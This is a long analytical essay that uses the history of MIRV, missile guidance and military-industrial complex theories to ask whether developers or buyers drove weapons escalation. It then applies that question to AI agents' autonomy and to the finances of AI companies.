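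Officials did this with other projects in the same years. In 1961 the Air Force studied multiple-warhead payloads for its Atlas, Titan and Minuteman missiles, and only the Minuteman version went ahead. The Mark 17, the large warhead that helped win over the Air Force, got as far as a development contract and a partial nuclear test before the program ended in January 1968. The Mark 18, which would have put a larger number of very small warheads on each missile, never went beyond studies. Even MIRV went onto only 550 of the 1,000 Minuteman missiles. In 2010 the Defense Department decided to return all remaining Minuteman IIIs to single warheads (*The Rise and Semi-Fall of MIRV*, Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2010).

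These refusals contradict the strict form of the technological imperative, which holds that whatever engineers can build gets deployed. They are weaker evidence against York's view that officials could not have stopped the development, because the research continued after officials declined to authorize the Mark 18. The Air Force began another program on small warheads in 1970, and when that ended in 1973 it started a third, which was still running when Buchonnet wrote in 1976.

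Leitenberg also offers a Soviet counterexample. Early Soviet missions to Venus ejected a second craft from one already in orbit, so Soviet engineers had at least a rudimentary version of the technique that Transtage used. Yet the Soviet Union did not deploy MIRVs on its land-based missiles until about 1975. This would count heavily against York if Soviet engineers also had small enough warheads and good enough guidance in the 1960s, but Leitenberg does not show that they did. The counterexample is also weaker because the Soviet Union did eventually deploy MIRVs.

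A weaker version of the imperative fits the American record better. Krepon writes in *Why MIRV?* that by 1969 President Richard Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger could still have given up MIRVs in arms talks with the Soviet Union, but they expected "firestorms in the Pentagon and on Capitol Hill" if they did. They still had a choice, but development had made it politically harder to give the weapon up. Some of the officers who had once needed persuading now presumably counted on having it.

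### Options and choices

Kosta Tsipis, a physicist who studied nuclear weapons, took a position between Zuckerman's and Leitenberg's. In a passage that Leitenberg quotes in the *Conclusion*, Tsipis described new weapons as combinations of "building blocks", technologies that matured separately. The Polaris submarine, for example, combined a portable nuclear reactor with inertial guidance, which tracks a vehicle's position without outside signals. Tsipis argued that leaders rarely order such a weapon into existence. In his account, laboratories and industry make a range of weapons possible, and leaders then choose which to fund, at what level and when.

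MIRV fits this description fairly well. Its building blocks included restartable rockets, onboard computers, better gyroscopes and small thermonuclear warheads, and officials combined them in one weapon while turning down others. Decoys show the limits of such choices, because the Air Force's demand and funding did not produce the technology it wanted. It sought decoys that would pass for warheads deep into the atmosphere, and it kept paying for them after studies had favored extra warheads. Engineers never met the specification, and Buchonnet reported in 1976 that none of the decoys had become operational.

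Leitenberg objects that many major weapons, including the atomic and hydrogen bombs, began with an order from the top. Tsipis had written that this "rarely" happens, so a few exceptions don't refute the claim. MIRV falls somewhere between an order from the top and a proposal from engineers. In December 1962 the research director did more than choose among existing options, because the intervention changed what the designers were working on. But the director could ask for a cluster of warheads only because engineers had been proposing one since 1957.

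The middle position fits almost any history, since somebody always proposes and somebody always approves. It becomes informative only with details about who prepared the options and what they left out. McNamara could hold down the number of missiles because engineers had worked out how to put more warheads on each one. If they had worked only on bigger missiles, he would still have made every decision, but he would have had different options.

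### One weapon and one customer

Commanders did not simply pass on the technicians' wishes, and some weapons that engineers had begun to develop stayed out of service. A single case can disprove a claim that something always happens, but MIRV cannot show how often officials ask first and how often laboratories do. Historians also chose to study MIRV because it was deployed and mattered a great deal, while weapons that officials quietly turned down attract fewer books. No one can rerun the 1960s without Transtage, or with a Defense Secretary content to buy more missiles, to see whether York was right that MIRVs would have arrived on time anyway.

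The case is least helpful on the question of money, because the same government paid for the research and bought the missiles. When Leitenberg writes that the scientists were doing what the state had hired them to do, he is describing both funding and demand, and nothing in the history of MIRV separates the two. AI companies get much of their research money from investors and sell the results to other people. If their researchers also do what they are paid to do, that would suggest that investors are the source of greater autonomy, but it would not show whether customers had wanted it.

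## How engineers created demand for accurate missiles, and how the Soviet system differed

A small warhead has to land very close to a missile silo to destroy it, so replacing one large warhead with several small ones made accurate guidance much more valuable. In *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), the sociologist Donald MacKenzie argued that engineers had to persuade the armed services that such guidance was possible and that the services needed it. He rejected the view that accuracy was a natural or inevitable result of technical change.

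MacKenzie's best-known example is an American laboratory. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista compared the United States with the Soviet Union, and his comparison helps show whether engineers start new weapons projects everywhere or only where institutions let them.

### Finding a position without outside signals

Inertial guidance uses only instruments inside the missile. Accelerometers measure acceleration and gyroscopes sense rotation. In the traditional design, both sit on a platform that can swivel, and small motors turn the platform back whenever the gyroscopes detect a twist. A computer adds up the accelerations to get the velocity, then adds up the velocities to get the position.

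Small errors grow in these sums. If an accelerometer reads too high by a constant amount a, then after time t the velocity is off by a × t and the position by a × t²/2. Suppose a is 0.0001 meters per second squared, about a hundred-thousandth of the acceleration due to gravity. After five minutes of powered flight, the position is off by only 4.5 meters, but the velocity is off by 3 centimeters per second. Over the next half hour of unpowered flight, that velocity error adds roughly another 54 meters. A drifting gyroscope adds more error because it tilts the platform, so the system assigns accelerations to the wrong directions.

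Missiles need much more accurate gyroscopes than airliners do. Aircraft navigation can use a gyroscope that drifts by a hundredth of a degree per hour. For the Small ICBM, a long-range missile that the United States proposed in the 1980s, the drift had to be 100 to 1,000 times smaller, according to MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996).

### Draper and his sponsors

Charles Stark Draper, an engineer and pilot, founded an instrument laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 1932. The laboratory now bears his name, and according to its official history, Draper (2019), its Mark 14 gunsight proved effective in battle in 1942. The gunsight made him famous in the armed services, and he used that reputation to promote long-distance navigation by gyroscope.

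The physicist George Gamow, who sat on an Air Force advisory panel on guidance, objected that the military was paying for something fundamentally impossible. *Inventing Accuracy* (Koch and Chanoch, 2011), a student essay named after MacKenzie's book, retells his account of what followed. Draper arranged a classified conference and invited Gamow, along with all the groups the Air Force was already funding to work on the problem. Gamow stayed away, the military took his absence as an admission that he was wrong, and the funding continued. In 1953 the laboratory's equipment guided a B-29 bomber from Massachusetts to California. Gamow was wrong, but the conference was a poor way to settle the question because the attendees' budgets depended on the answer.

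According to Koch and Chanoch, Draper also trained future customers through his graduate program at MIT, which produced influential members of what MacKenzie calls the "guidance mafia". This group influenced the Air Force's choice between radio and inertial guidance for its first long-range missiles. Radio was then thought to be more accurate, but an enemy might jam it. Advocates of inertial guidance argued that accuracy was not very important, since the plan was to deliver one massive blow. After inertial guidance won and its competitors were gone, accuracy became a major consideration in American strategy.

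If this summary is right, Draper's allies played down accuracy when their system was less accurate, and later benefited from its importance. Their argument may still have been honest, since resistance to jamming was a real advantage and a missile aimed at a city doesn't need to be very accurate. But the people arguing over what a missile needed also had a stake in the answer.

The sociologist John Law called this sort of work "heterogeneous engineering". Such an engineer assembles people, money and organizations as well as parts, because the device will fail if any of these is missing. The requirement and the product take shape together, so the work goes further than lobbying for a finished product. Draper's graduates and his conference were arguably as necessary to inertial guidance as his gyroscopes. By the later 1950s his laboratory was working on ballistic missiles for the Air Force and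 then for the Navy, and it designed the guidance for Polaris, the first American ballistic missile launched from submarines, according to the laboratory's website.

Money alone explains little of this. The laboratory was part of a university and had no shareholders, and MacKenzie describes Draper as pursuing "ultimate accuracy". When laser gyroscopes appeared in the 1960s, Draper thought they were a distraction from refining mechanical ones. This looks like a push from researchers, who used contracts to continue their work. But the laboratory still needed those contracts, which gave it a reason to see its next improvement as important.

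### What the airlines wanted

Airlines also used inertial navigation, but they never asked for extreme accuracy. They accepted an average error of two nautical miles per hour of flight and cared more about reliability, cost and size. Gyroscopes therefore have no built-in tendency to become more accurate. MacKenzie's contrast between missiles and airliners is strong evidence against technological determinism. It is weaker evidence against demand pull, because missile buyers may have got accuracy for the same reason airlines got reliability, which is that they wanted it.

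The history of the laser gyroscope, which MacKenzie reconstructed partly from interviews, shows how much builders could influence what even the airlines wanted. The device sends two beams of light around a closed path in opposite directions. Rotation makes their frequencies differ slightly, and the difference gives the rate of turn. Engineers at Sperry got one working in January 1963. By 1975 a system from its rival Honeywell was accurate enough for aircraft.

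Honeywell's laser navigation system was also bulky. In the late 1970s a committee of airlines, aircraft manufacturers and electronics companies was writing the specification for navigation systems in new airliners. Honeywell's system could meet any plausible accuracy requirement, but it would have been excluded if the committee had specified too small a box. Honeywell's representatives met every committee member individually, and the company bought advertisements at airport gates where the delegates would see them. The committee settled on a box 25% larger than the mechanical systems needed. The specification still allowed mechanical systems, so Honeywell also had to offer a low price.

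Honeywell's engineers also used the customer, Boeing, to persuade their own managers to build a factory before the company had a contract. The night before a crucial meeting with Honeywell's top executives, engineers from both companies met at a Honeywell engineer's house to prepare. The next day, as planned, the Boeing engineers said that Honeywell had to invest if it wanted its system on Boeing's planes. Boeing's engineers did want the laser system, but Honeywell's own staff had helped arrange the message their executives heard. Minutes of the meeting would probably have looked like plain demand pull.

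The executives expected the investment to be profitable. Honeywell set its price partly on a forecast of 12,000 sales for military aircraft, which proved far too optimistic in the short term. In the mid-1980s, people in the industry believed the company had not yet recovered its costs, even though it held around half the world market for civil inertial systems. Expected revenue can drive a decision even if it arrives slowly, so a developer's later losses don't show that money was unimportant to it.

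### Investing in the expected winner

Some economists describe technologies as following "natural trajectories", such as the steady shrinking of electronic components. MacKenzie accepts that such patterns exist but objects to the word "natural". He argues that a trajectory lasts partly because people expect it to, which he calls a self-fulfilling prophecy. Investors and engineers put their effort where they think progress will come, and that effort helps produce the progress.

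Between 1975 and the early 1980s, makers of navigation equipment had to guess whether lasers would replace mechanical gyroscopes. All but one of the major firms decided that they could not risk not having a laser system. One of these firms, Kearfott, stopped work on a promising new mechanical design after hearing of Honeywell's success. An advocate of the laser told MacKenzie that mechanical gyroscopes had lost even if they were better, because they lacked "technology charisma". By the end of the decade, laser systems looked superior in aircraft. Supporters of mechanical systems claimed that these could match laser systems with equal funding, but nobody would spend the tens of millions of dollars needed to test that claim.

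Expectations can also limit ambition. From the mid-1960s to the early 1980s, supercomputer designers broadly agreed on how quickly their machines should improve, for example tenfold every five years. The designer of the ETA10 supercomputer told MacKenzie that he began by deciding it must be ten times as fast as its predecessor. An expert told him that new chips would make it four times as fast, so he used multiple processors to get the remaining factor of 2.5. Designers could have aimed higher, but a faster machine would have cost more and been more likely to fail.

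Some people feared more accurate missiles because the ability to destroy silos might tempt a government to strike first. According to MacKenzie, they often felt unable to resist because they assumed that greater accuracy was coming and that no arms control agreement could stop it. Their failure to oppose greater accuracy helped make it possible.

Engineers sometimes wanted rivals for the same reason. Sperry's managers had rejected the original laser proposal as infeasible, so once the prototype worked, the engineers publicized it as widely as they could, knowing that this might attract competitors. They could then cite the competitors' interest when arguing with their own managers. Researchers at Delco, the one major firm that avoided lasers, also saw the advantage of having competitors, but no one copied their alternative. A company may therefore be truthful when it says it is responding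 to a rival, even if some of its employees welcomed the competition.

MacKenzie accepts that many predictions fail because of physical or social obstacles, even when people believe them. In 1984 Honeywell and Litton received a total of $135.7 million to develop laser guidance for the Small ICBM. The Air Force eventually decided that lasers could not provide the required accuracy and chose to modify an existing mechanical system. Its adviser, Draper's laboratory, had an obvious conflict of interest because it had spent decades on mechanical gyroscopes. But the required accuracy was close to a physical limit on laser gyroscopes of that size, so the advice may well have been correct.

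### American initiative and Soviet response

Draper could call a conference, train his future sponsors and sell to two armed services. According to Evangelista's *Innovation and the Arms Race* (1988), Draper's Soviet counterparts had far fewer such opportunities. Evangelista drew on declassified intelligence analyses, Soviet Academy of Sciences documents, weapons designers' memoirs and Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev's taped reminiscences. He found that the United States usually introduced new military technology first and that the Soviet Union typically reacted.

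American and Soviet weapons went through different stages. In the American sequence, scientists and military officials see that a weapon is possible and begin to promote it. They win support until the weapon has a strong constituency within the bureaucracy. A foreign threat becomes the justification only after that. By the time senior officials weigh the threat, many of the people advising them already want the weapon.

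In the Soviet system, secrecy and rigid hierarchy discouraged researchers from starting projects. The effective orders came from the leadership, usually after an American innovation, and it then concentrated resources on a response and had the weapon mass-produced. *How technology fuels the arms race*, a 1988 article in the magazine *Technology Review*, calls the American approach "bottom up" and the Soviet approach "top down". It adds that the American approach encouraged a belief that innovation is the surest guarantee of national security, which presumably made it easier to win support for the next proposal.

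Evangelista's main case was tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for use on a battlefield rather than against an enemy's homeland. His doctoral dissertation, *Technological innovation and the arms race*, compared how the two countries developed them in the 1950s and found that both followed the expected pattern. The US Army was particularly interested in these weapons because it had lost a contest with the Air Force over long-range nuclear weapons, and battlefield weapons offered it a nuclear role of its own. The dissertation also suggests that two later American innovations, the neutron bomb and advanced conventional weapons, followed a similar path.

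The order of events is the most useful part of this evidence. If officials had been responding to a threat, the threat should have come up before the weapon had backers. A threat raised only later may still have persuaded people to buy the weapon, but it can't explain why anyone began work on it.

Evangelista also proposed that the United States restrain its innovation in return for Soviet cuts in quantity, since American strength lay in new technology and Soviet strength in numbers. Each side would then limit the part of the arms race that its own system tended to drive.

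### Objections to the comparison

In Evangelista's American pattern, the initiative for new weapons comes from people low in the hierarchy. This does not show that it comes from developers, although the pattern is often taken as evidence that developers drive weapons. His initiators include military officials as well as scientists, and officers belong to the organizations that buy and use the weapons. An artillery officer who asks for a nuclear shell is closer to a customer than to a developer.

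Soviet industry was set up to mass-produce fairly simple goods and lagged behind in electronics, so it might have followed American innovations even if its researchers had been free to propose whatever they liked. With only two countries to compare, it is hard to separate the effect of organization from that of industrial weakness. Discouraged ideas also leave fewer records than successful ones, so Soviet researchers may have proposed more than the documents show. Nor did the Soviet Union always follow. In 1957, it tested an intercontinental missile and launched a satellite before the United States did either.

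MacKenzie reviewed Evangelista's book in *International Security* in 1989. He described the conventional view of weapons development, in which leaders assess threats and then choose or pay for technologies to meet them. In that view, he wrote, "Strategic goals come first, technology follows." Evangelista's Soviet cases fit this view fairly well, with American weapons as the threat, but his American cases nearly reverse it. The book therefore undermines any general theory that politicians always lead or that technologists always do.

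MacKenzie also thought that studies of a single innovation cover too short a time, because the relationship between strategy and technology changes slowly. This objection applies to the case of tactical weapons in the 1950s. A program that lasted decades could move from one of Evangelista's patterns toward the other even if the country's political system stayed the same.

### How civilians lost control of the submarine missiles

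The US Navy's program for submarine-launched ballistic missiles lasted from 1955 to 1990 and produced five missiles, beginning with Polaris. Its early and late years look quite different. In the 1950s the strategic situation, the technology and the office in charge were all new. The office had no established routines and needed political support to survive, so it had good reason to follow the strategy that civilian leaders set. Political scientists call such a period a "critical juncture", when several paths are open and the choice among them shapes what comes later.

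The civilians' control then declined quickly, and three processes help explain why. First, the program accumulated staff, contacts and equipment that a change of direction would have wasted. Second, its people came to understand the outside world through the problems they already worked on. The political scientist Lynn Eden calls this an "organizational frame", and it can outlast the reasons it was created because the people who remember those reasons retire. Third, each improvement made the existing technology a better starting point than an untried alternative.

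By the mid-1970s, American strategy put more weight on prompt, precise strikes against hardened military targets, and the Navy's missile program could not fully adapt. Civilian leaders tried to take a larger part in research and development, but this did not restore their control. Graham Spinardi, who wrote a history of the program, concluded that the technology was not completely out of control but was not under much control either. He writes that the Navy designed the program's last missile, Trident II, to destroy hardened targets, but other researchers deny that the Navy ever responded directly to the new strategy.

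This case complicates the idea that laboratories always press for greater accuracy. Draper's laboratory offered more accuracy than its sponsors had thought to request, whereas the Navy's program was slow to provide what the strategists wanted. Both had some independence from their funders, which can delay an escalation as well as start one. Attributing the Navy's delay to routine and habit has a weakness, though, because almost any delay can be explained that way after the fact. Accurate guidance from a moving submarine was technically difficult, so some delay would have occurred even if the engineers had done everything the strategists asked.

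### Testing these ideas on AI developers

Chaudhury (2019) suggests in *Donald MacKenzie's Inventing Accuracy and the Science Wars* that MacKenzie's ideas about accuracy and testing could apply to AI. The most direct way to apply them would be to find out whether developers help write the benchmarks and requirements that their products then meet. For each benchmark or requirement, a researcher would need to know who proposed it, whether the proposer's product could already meet it, and which other standard it displaced.

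The criteria used to judge a technology can affect whether it succeeds. Radio guidance lost partly because advocates of rival systems shifted attention from accuracy to jamming, and the laser gyroscope succeeded partly because a committee allowed a larger box. Buyers of AI agents could ask for long unattended runs, few errors, or work that a person can check quickly. If their contracts first specified error rates, and began to specify unattended hours only after developers had advertised them, that would be evidence that developers had shaped the demand. Contracts that asked for unattended work before any developer offered it would be evidence against this.

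Anthropic's test of its approval prompts shows why it matters who designs a test. Anthropic chose the dangerous commands, and its own classifier was better than human testers at catching them. The result may be sound, but it would be more persuasive if customers or an independent laboratory had chosen the commands. METR's time-horizon measurements are less open to this objection because METR sets the tasks itself.

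METR's trend also offers a rough test of the self-fulfilling prophecy. Supercomputer designers treated a published rate of progress as both a target and a limit. If AI companies had treated METR's rate the same way, progress should have stayed close to it. Time horizons now double about twice as fast as METR first estimated, so the estimate evidently did not limit progress, although it may have encouraged companies to go faster. However, time horizons measure capability, not autonomy. A test for autonomy would examine whether companies stop improving their approval tools because they believe people will soon stop approving an agent's steps. Plans such as OpenAI's for an automated researcher could also become self-fulfilling if engineers and investors begin to treat them as a schedule.

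Evangelista's comparison of countries suggests looking at how companies organize their research. Where staff can build and release tools without much central approval, employees should use the more autonomous version first, customers should then get it as a preview, and it should later become the default, with competitors mentioned late in the process. Claude Code's auto mode fits parts of this sequence, since it was already the default for Anthropic's own staff when the company announced the change for customers. Where executives or a government must approve each project, the change should come later, soon after a rival's release, and reach all users quickly. Simply comparing companies would have the same flaw as comparing countries, because the more centralized companies might also have weaker models. A better case would be a company that moved release decisions from product teams to its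 board while keeping roughly the same staff, models and customers.

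## Whether contractors' need for revenue decided what was bought

Draper's laboratory had no shareholders, but the companies that built missiles and bombers did, and their factories cost money even when idle. These companies are therefore a more direct test of the funding explanation than the laboratories. President Dwight Eisenhower used his last televised speech, on 17 January 1961, to warn against "unwarranted influence, whether sought or unsought, by the military-industrial complex". In the National Archives' transcript, *President Dwight D. Eisenhower's Farewell Address (1961)*, he also says that the United States had no arms industry before the Second World War, and that it now spent more on military security each year than all its corporations earned in net income.

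Eisenhower claimed less than many people who quote him do. He said there was an "imperative need" for the industry, spoke of a potential for misplaced power, and named no weapon that contractors had forced on the government. His warning also covered "unsought" influence. An official who hesitates to cancel a bomber because a town depends on the factory is under the industry's influence even if nobody from the company has contacted them.

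Later writers turned the warning into a causal theory, building on the sociologist C. Wright Mills, who had described a similar alliance in 1956. *Testing the Theory of the Military-Industrial Complex* (Rosen, 1973) summarizes the theory as follows. International tension leads to high military spending, which creates groups that depend on it: officers, managers and owners of arms companies, officials, and legislators with factories in their districts. These groups support one another, outweigh any opposition, and keep spending high by exaggerating foreign threats. CSBA's *The US Defense Industrial Base* says the Cold War and North Korea's invasion of South Korea in 1950 made the industry's emergence "more or less unavoidable". The two accounts are compatible, because a real threat could have created an industry that later exaggerated threats.

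A contractor's need for revenue could affect how much the government buys, which company gets the order, or what the weapon can do. Only the last of these resembles a rise in the autonomy of AI products. Buying fifty more bombers of an existing type to save a factory may waste money, but it doesn't change what the bomber can do.

### Follow-on orders and bail-outs

The political scientist James Kurth proposed the most specific version of the theory in 1972 and 1973. According to his "follow-on imperative", when a large production line is about to finish one weapon, the government orders another from it, usually similar but technically more advanced. He traced this pattern at the main aerospace contractors, including Boeing, General Dynamics, Grumman, Lockheed, McDonnell Douglas and North American Rockwell. In *Why We Buy The Weapons We Do* (1984), Kurth compared this explanation with strategic,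 bureaucratic and democratic ones, using the major weapons decisions of the Kennedy, Johnson and Nixon administrations.

His separate "bail-out imperative" is the claim that the government gives orders to companies in financial trouble. A healthy company whose production line is running out of work should get an order under the follow-on imperative but not the bail-out imperative. The reverse is true for a failing company with a busy line.

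The table shows successive aircraft built at two plants. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Life on the Line* describes the Fort Worth, Texas, plant, which General Dynamics ran before Lockheed. 50SKYSHADES's *Y'all keep flying* covers Lockheed's plant in Marietta, Georgia.

| Plant | Old aircraft | New aircraft | When the new order came |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fort Worth | B-58 bomber, last delivered October 1962 | F-111 fighter-bomber, contract November 1962 | A month after the old line ended |
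| Fort Worth | F-111, last delivered 1976 | F-16 fighter, selected January 1975 | A year or more before |
| Marietta | C-141 transport, last delivered 1968 | C-5 transport, contract 1965 | About three years before |
| Fort Worth | F-16, last one left the plant in December 2017 | F-35 fighter, contract October 2001 | Sixteen years before |

The F-111 fits Kurth's theory closely. General Dynamics had just lost about $425 million on two airliners, so it needed a bail-out as well as a follow-on order. Military evaluators had recommended Boeing's design, but Defense Secretary McNamara overruled them. He said General Dynamics's Air Force and Navy versions would share more parts, which would save money. That may have been the real reason, since he was pressing the services to share equipment in other programs too. The follow-on imperative, the bail-out imperative and McNamara's explanation all lead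 to the same contract, so the contract can't show which of them explains the decision.

The other rows show how flexible the timing can be. A new aircraft has a contract date, a first flight and a first delivery, often years apart, and at least one of them will usually fall close to the end of the old production line. Even an exact match would not show that the contractor's need for revenue decided the purchase. An air force buys most aircraft of one type within a few years, so they age together, and planners have to start on a successor while the factory is still finishing the old order. It is also often sensible to give the work to a plant with experienced staff.

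Governments also keep factories open for strategic reasons. *Politics and Defense Capabilities* (*Strategic Studies Quarterly*, 2014) lists protecting the defense industrial base as one of three reasons politicians commonly give for changing military programs. It suggests that local jobs are often the real motive. But a government that expects to need bombers in a future war has a reason to pay for an idle bomber plant now. In that case, an order that rescues the company also gives the government something it wants.

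The two explanations are easier to tell apart when a factory runs out of work at a different time than its aircraft need replacing. If the government ordered a successor when a production line had run out of work but its aircraft were still nearly new, that would support Kurth's explanation. If the government replaced old aircraft promptly even when every suitable factory was busy, ordinary replacement would be the better explanation.

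### What the early tests found

The studies that Rosen collected in 1973 gave the theory mixed support. Military work was no more profitable than other work, and most American corporations made less than half of their sales from it. One study of how stock market averages responded to signs that the Vietnam War was winding down found that investors apparently expected peace to raise profits. This counts against the claim that business in general wanted the war. But most companies sold little to the military, so the averages are almost no evidence of what arms manufacturers wanted.

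Members of Congress whose districts depended on defense were not significantly more hawkish than others. Rosen concluded that the military-industrial complex works mainly through shared beliefs about foreign threats, and only secondarily through lobbying. That is possible, but it makes the theory very hard to disprove, because a difference between districts would have supported it, and Rosen took the lack of one as a sign that the beliefs had spread everywhere. Some of Rosen's contributors, including Slater and Nardin, doubted that the theory was useful, while Rosen thought it had survived "remarkably" well.

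The finding closest to the funding question is Rosen's report that new weapons tend to move from development to production without resistance, especially when major production lines are idle. However, Kurth wrote the book's chapter on aerospace production lines, so this finding largely repeats Kurth's argument rather than independently supporting it. Rosen also recommended that governments decide on production while factories are busy and companies need the work less. Following this advice would also test the theory, because approvals should become rarer if idle factories had been driving them.

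Later statistical work has mostly examined legislators, and its findings also conflict. The political scientist Kenneth Mayer concluded in 1991 that members of Congress had little influence over which company won a major weapons contract. In 2014 Rebecca Thorpe found that members were more likely to support military spending when their districts' economies relied heavily on it. Both could be right, because voting for a larger budget is different from choosing a supplier. Legislators who favor military spending may also help bring contractors to their districts, which could explain part of Thorpe's correlation.

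The theory's vagueness makes these disagreements harder to settle. *Beyond the Iron Triangle* (Salisbury, 2024) found that writers on the military-industrial complex usually assume a definition or give only part of one. Salisbury argues that nobody planned the complex's effects, and cites its waste and inefficiency as evidence. The conclusion is plausible but the evidence is weak, because the company that sells an overpriced weapon can benefit even when the country loses.

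### The decline of Curtiss-Wright

Curtiss-Wright was one of the largest American military contractors of the Second World War. According to *Curtiss-Wright Corporation*, a company history on Encyclopedia.com, it employed 180,000 people and built about 143,000 aircraft engines. After the war it badly needed new orders. The Air Force ordered the company's XF-87 night fighter in 1948 but canceled the order within months and chose a Northrop aircraft instead. Curtiss-Wright sold none of its postwar designs to the military, closed plants and became a subcontractor, according to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission's *The Curtiss-Wright Corporation*.

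In 2000 the political scientist Eugene Gholz used the history of Curtiss-Wright to challenge theories of the military-industrial complex. The company is a good test because it was so large. If contractors' needs decided what the government bought, Curtiss-Wright should have been among the first to benefit.

The case refutes the claim that the government always rescues a large contractor, but it hardly affects a claim about how likely a rescue is. Suppose the government rescues 80% of large contractors that run short of work. In a group of ten such companies, the chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. If it rescues only 40%, the chance is above 99.9%. A historian who looks for a failure will probably find one at either rate, so finding one is weak evidence about which rate is right. Measuring the rate would require a list of every large contractor that ran short of work, whatever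 happened to it next, and a comparison with contractors that had plenty of orders.

The Curtiss-Wright case is also limited as evidence because the company's aircraft business collapsed in the late 1940s, before the Korean War created the permanent arms industry that the theory describes. The military also kept buying the company's engines, including one for the F-84F fighter-bomber. The company's large aircraft plant in Columbus, Ohio, stayed in military work because North American Aviation took it over in 1950. The case is therefore strong evidence against a guarantee for companies but weaker evidence against Kurth's version, which concerns production lines.

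The end of the Cold War put many contractors in a similar position at once. In 1993 Defense Secretary Les Aspin invited fifteen defense executives to a dinner, later known as the Last Supper. Officials told them that the Pentagon had three suppliers of bombers and needed one, and had five makers of rocket motors and needed two. In the usual account, the dinner started a wave of mergers that left five giant companies, though *The Myths of the Last Supper* (2025) disputes this. Either way, the government told these companies that it would not support them all, even though they needed work.

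The Fort Worth plant kept building F-16s after General Dynamics sold it to Lockheed in 1993, which again shows that a factory's work can continue without the company that owned it. A Cato Institute paper cites Jacques Gansler, a senior Pentagon official under President Clinton, who argued that government depots, arsenals and laboratories shrank less than private contractors because Congress and the services supported them. These public facilities had no shareholders, so local jobs and the services' own interests explain their protection better than profit does.

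### How much the government buys

Contractors try to increase military spending. POGO's *Top Military Contractors Poised to Profit from $1.5 Trillion Pentagon Budget* calculates that six of them spent about $21.2 million on lobbying in the first quarter of 2026. *The Military-Industrial Complex*, a paper from the Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, explains why lobbying can work. A few companies gain a lot from each program while all taxpayers share the cost, so the companies have much more reason to lobby than any one taxpayer does. But the amount spent doesn't measure lobbying's effect, and Congress might have passed a similar budget without it.

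The evidence that contractors decide the size of the military budget is weak. In the early 1990s, official projections showed weapons purchases falling by more than half in real terms between 1985 and 1997. The main Cold War contractors could not prevent this, although purchases might have fallen further without them. The budget grew strongly again after the September 11 attacks in 2001, which suggests that threats affect it more than contractors' needs do.

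### Who gets the order

Companies and their allies in Congress have more influence over who gets the work than over what is bought. The F-35 fighter uses a Pratt & Whitney engine made mostly in Connecticut. According to Roll Call's *Defense No Alternative* (2011), Congress had insisted for 15 years on also funding a General Electric version, made primarily in Ohio and Indiana, and the Pentagon had objected for the last four. Supporters reasonably argued that competition would lower the price. The government stopped funding the General Electric engine in 2011.

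This is moderately strong evidence of political influence, but it doesn't show that the company's need for revenue was the cause. The legislators who supported the General Electric engine could have wanted jobs in their states even if the company had been thriving. Smith, in *Defence Acquisition and Procurement*, says arms firms have considerable market and political power, and *The Many Lines of Defense* attributes weapons purchases to a shifting balance among companies, military services and legislators, in which no single group usually decides.

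Dunne and Sköns (2021), in *New technology and the U.S. military industrial complex*, give another reason why the same main contractors kept winning contracts during the Cold War. Selling to the Pentagon required contacts and knowledge of its elaborate rules, which newcomers lacked. An established contractor could therefore keep winning even if no official cared whether it needed the work.

### What the weapons can do

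A contractor that needs revenue does not always have to offer a more capable weapon. The Fort Worth plant built F-16s for more than 40 years, and the Marietta plant has built versions of the C-130 transport for about 60. Both designs improved over that time, but repeat orders for the same basic aircraft kept the production lines open. The need for revenue is more likely to raise capability once the buyer has enough of the old model, because the company can then keep its factory busy only by persuading the buyer that the old model is no longer good enough. Software companies reach this point sooner, because a customer rarely needs a second copy of the same program.

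The market's structure also encouraged ambitious designs. Dunne and Sköns argue that having a single government buyer led to an emphasis on performance over cost. The government often paid for research and bore the risk, so a company could propose a weapon that was hard to develop without risking much of its own money. Companies also made "buy-ins", in which they understated the cost or risk to win a contract and recovered the loss when the terms changed. These incentives would lead to weapons more advanced than a careful buyer would choose. However, the armed services also wanted advanced weapons, so it is hard to say how much difference the companies' incentives made.

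The Stimson Center's *Welcome to the Defense Death Spiral* shows that more capable aircraft can sell in smaller numbers. The military planned to buy 132 B-2 bombers and 750 F-22 fighters, but rising costs cut those purchases to 21 and 187. A company that wanted long production runs would have done better with a simpler aircraft. But development contracts also bring in money, and a company may choose an advanced design that is almost sure to get funding over a cheap one that the services don't want.

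The best reason for doubt is Kurth's own conclusion that the follow-on and bail-out imperatives explained many purchases but did not easily fit MIRV. He found strategic and bureaucratic explanations more plausible for MIRV, and decided that no single theory was enough. MIRV is the case most like an increase in autonomy, because it changed what a missile could do, not just how many missiles the country bought or from whom.

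The direct evidence that contractors' need for revenue made weapons more capable is weak, though the mechanism is plausible. Most of it comes from studies of single programs. The Naval History and Heritage Command notes that journalists, consultants and teachers at Pentagon schools wrote many of these studies, and such authors may prefer to write about programs that went badly wrong. Stronger evidence would be a series of cases in which companies short of work won approval for capabilities that no military service had requested, while companies with full order books made similar proposals and failed.

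## What AI companies' finances and stated plans show

Researchers now have better financial evidence about AI companies than most historians of weapons programs had about theirs. On 26 October 2026, Anthropic published the prospectus for its stock market listing, and it added third-quarter results a week later. OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025 leaked in June. These documents show what the companies earn and how much they have agreed to spend, and Anthropic's also describes its plans. But a prospectus doesn't record why a developer removed a prompt asking users to approve a product's actions.

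### Revenue, losses and computing commitments

The table draws on Sacra's *Anthropic*, an analyst profile that uses the prospectus; CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026); and 杨's *OpenAI财务数据* (2026), a Chinese report on OpenAI's leaked accounts. The columns cover different periods, so they show each company's rough scale but not which is doing better.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
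|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $33.2 billion, January to September 2026 | $13.1 billion, 2025 |
| Revenue in the previous full year | $4.6 billion, 2025 | $3.7 billion, 2024 |
| Operating loss | $1.3 billion | $20.9 billion |
| Net loss | $104.0 billion | $38.5 billion |
| Latest private funding round | $65 billion, May 2026 | $122 billion, early 2026 |
| Public share sale | $81.3 billion, November 2026 | Draft papers filed, June 2026 |
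| Computing plans | $895.4 billion in commitments, running to 2045 | About $600 billion by 2030, as told to investors |

Most of each net loss is an accounting effect. Both companies had raised money through investments that convert into shares, which accountants record as a larger debt when the company's valuation rises. OpenAI's 2025 loss was about $8 billion without such non-cash items, according to 财联社's *上市前夕“负重”狂奔！OpenAI去年支出高达340亿美元* (2026).

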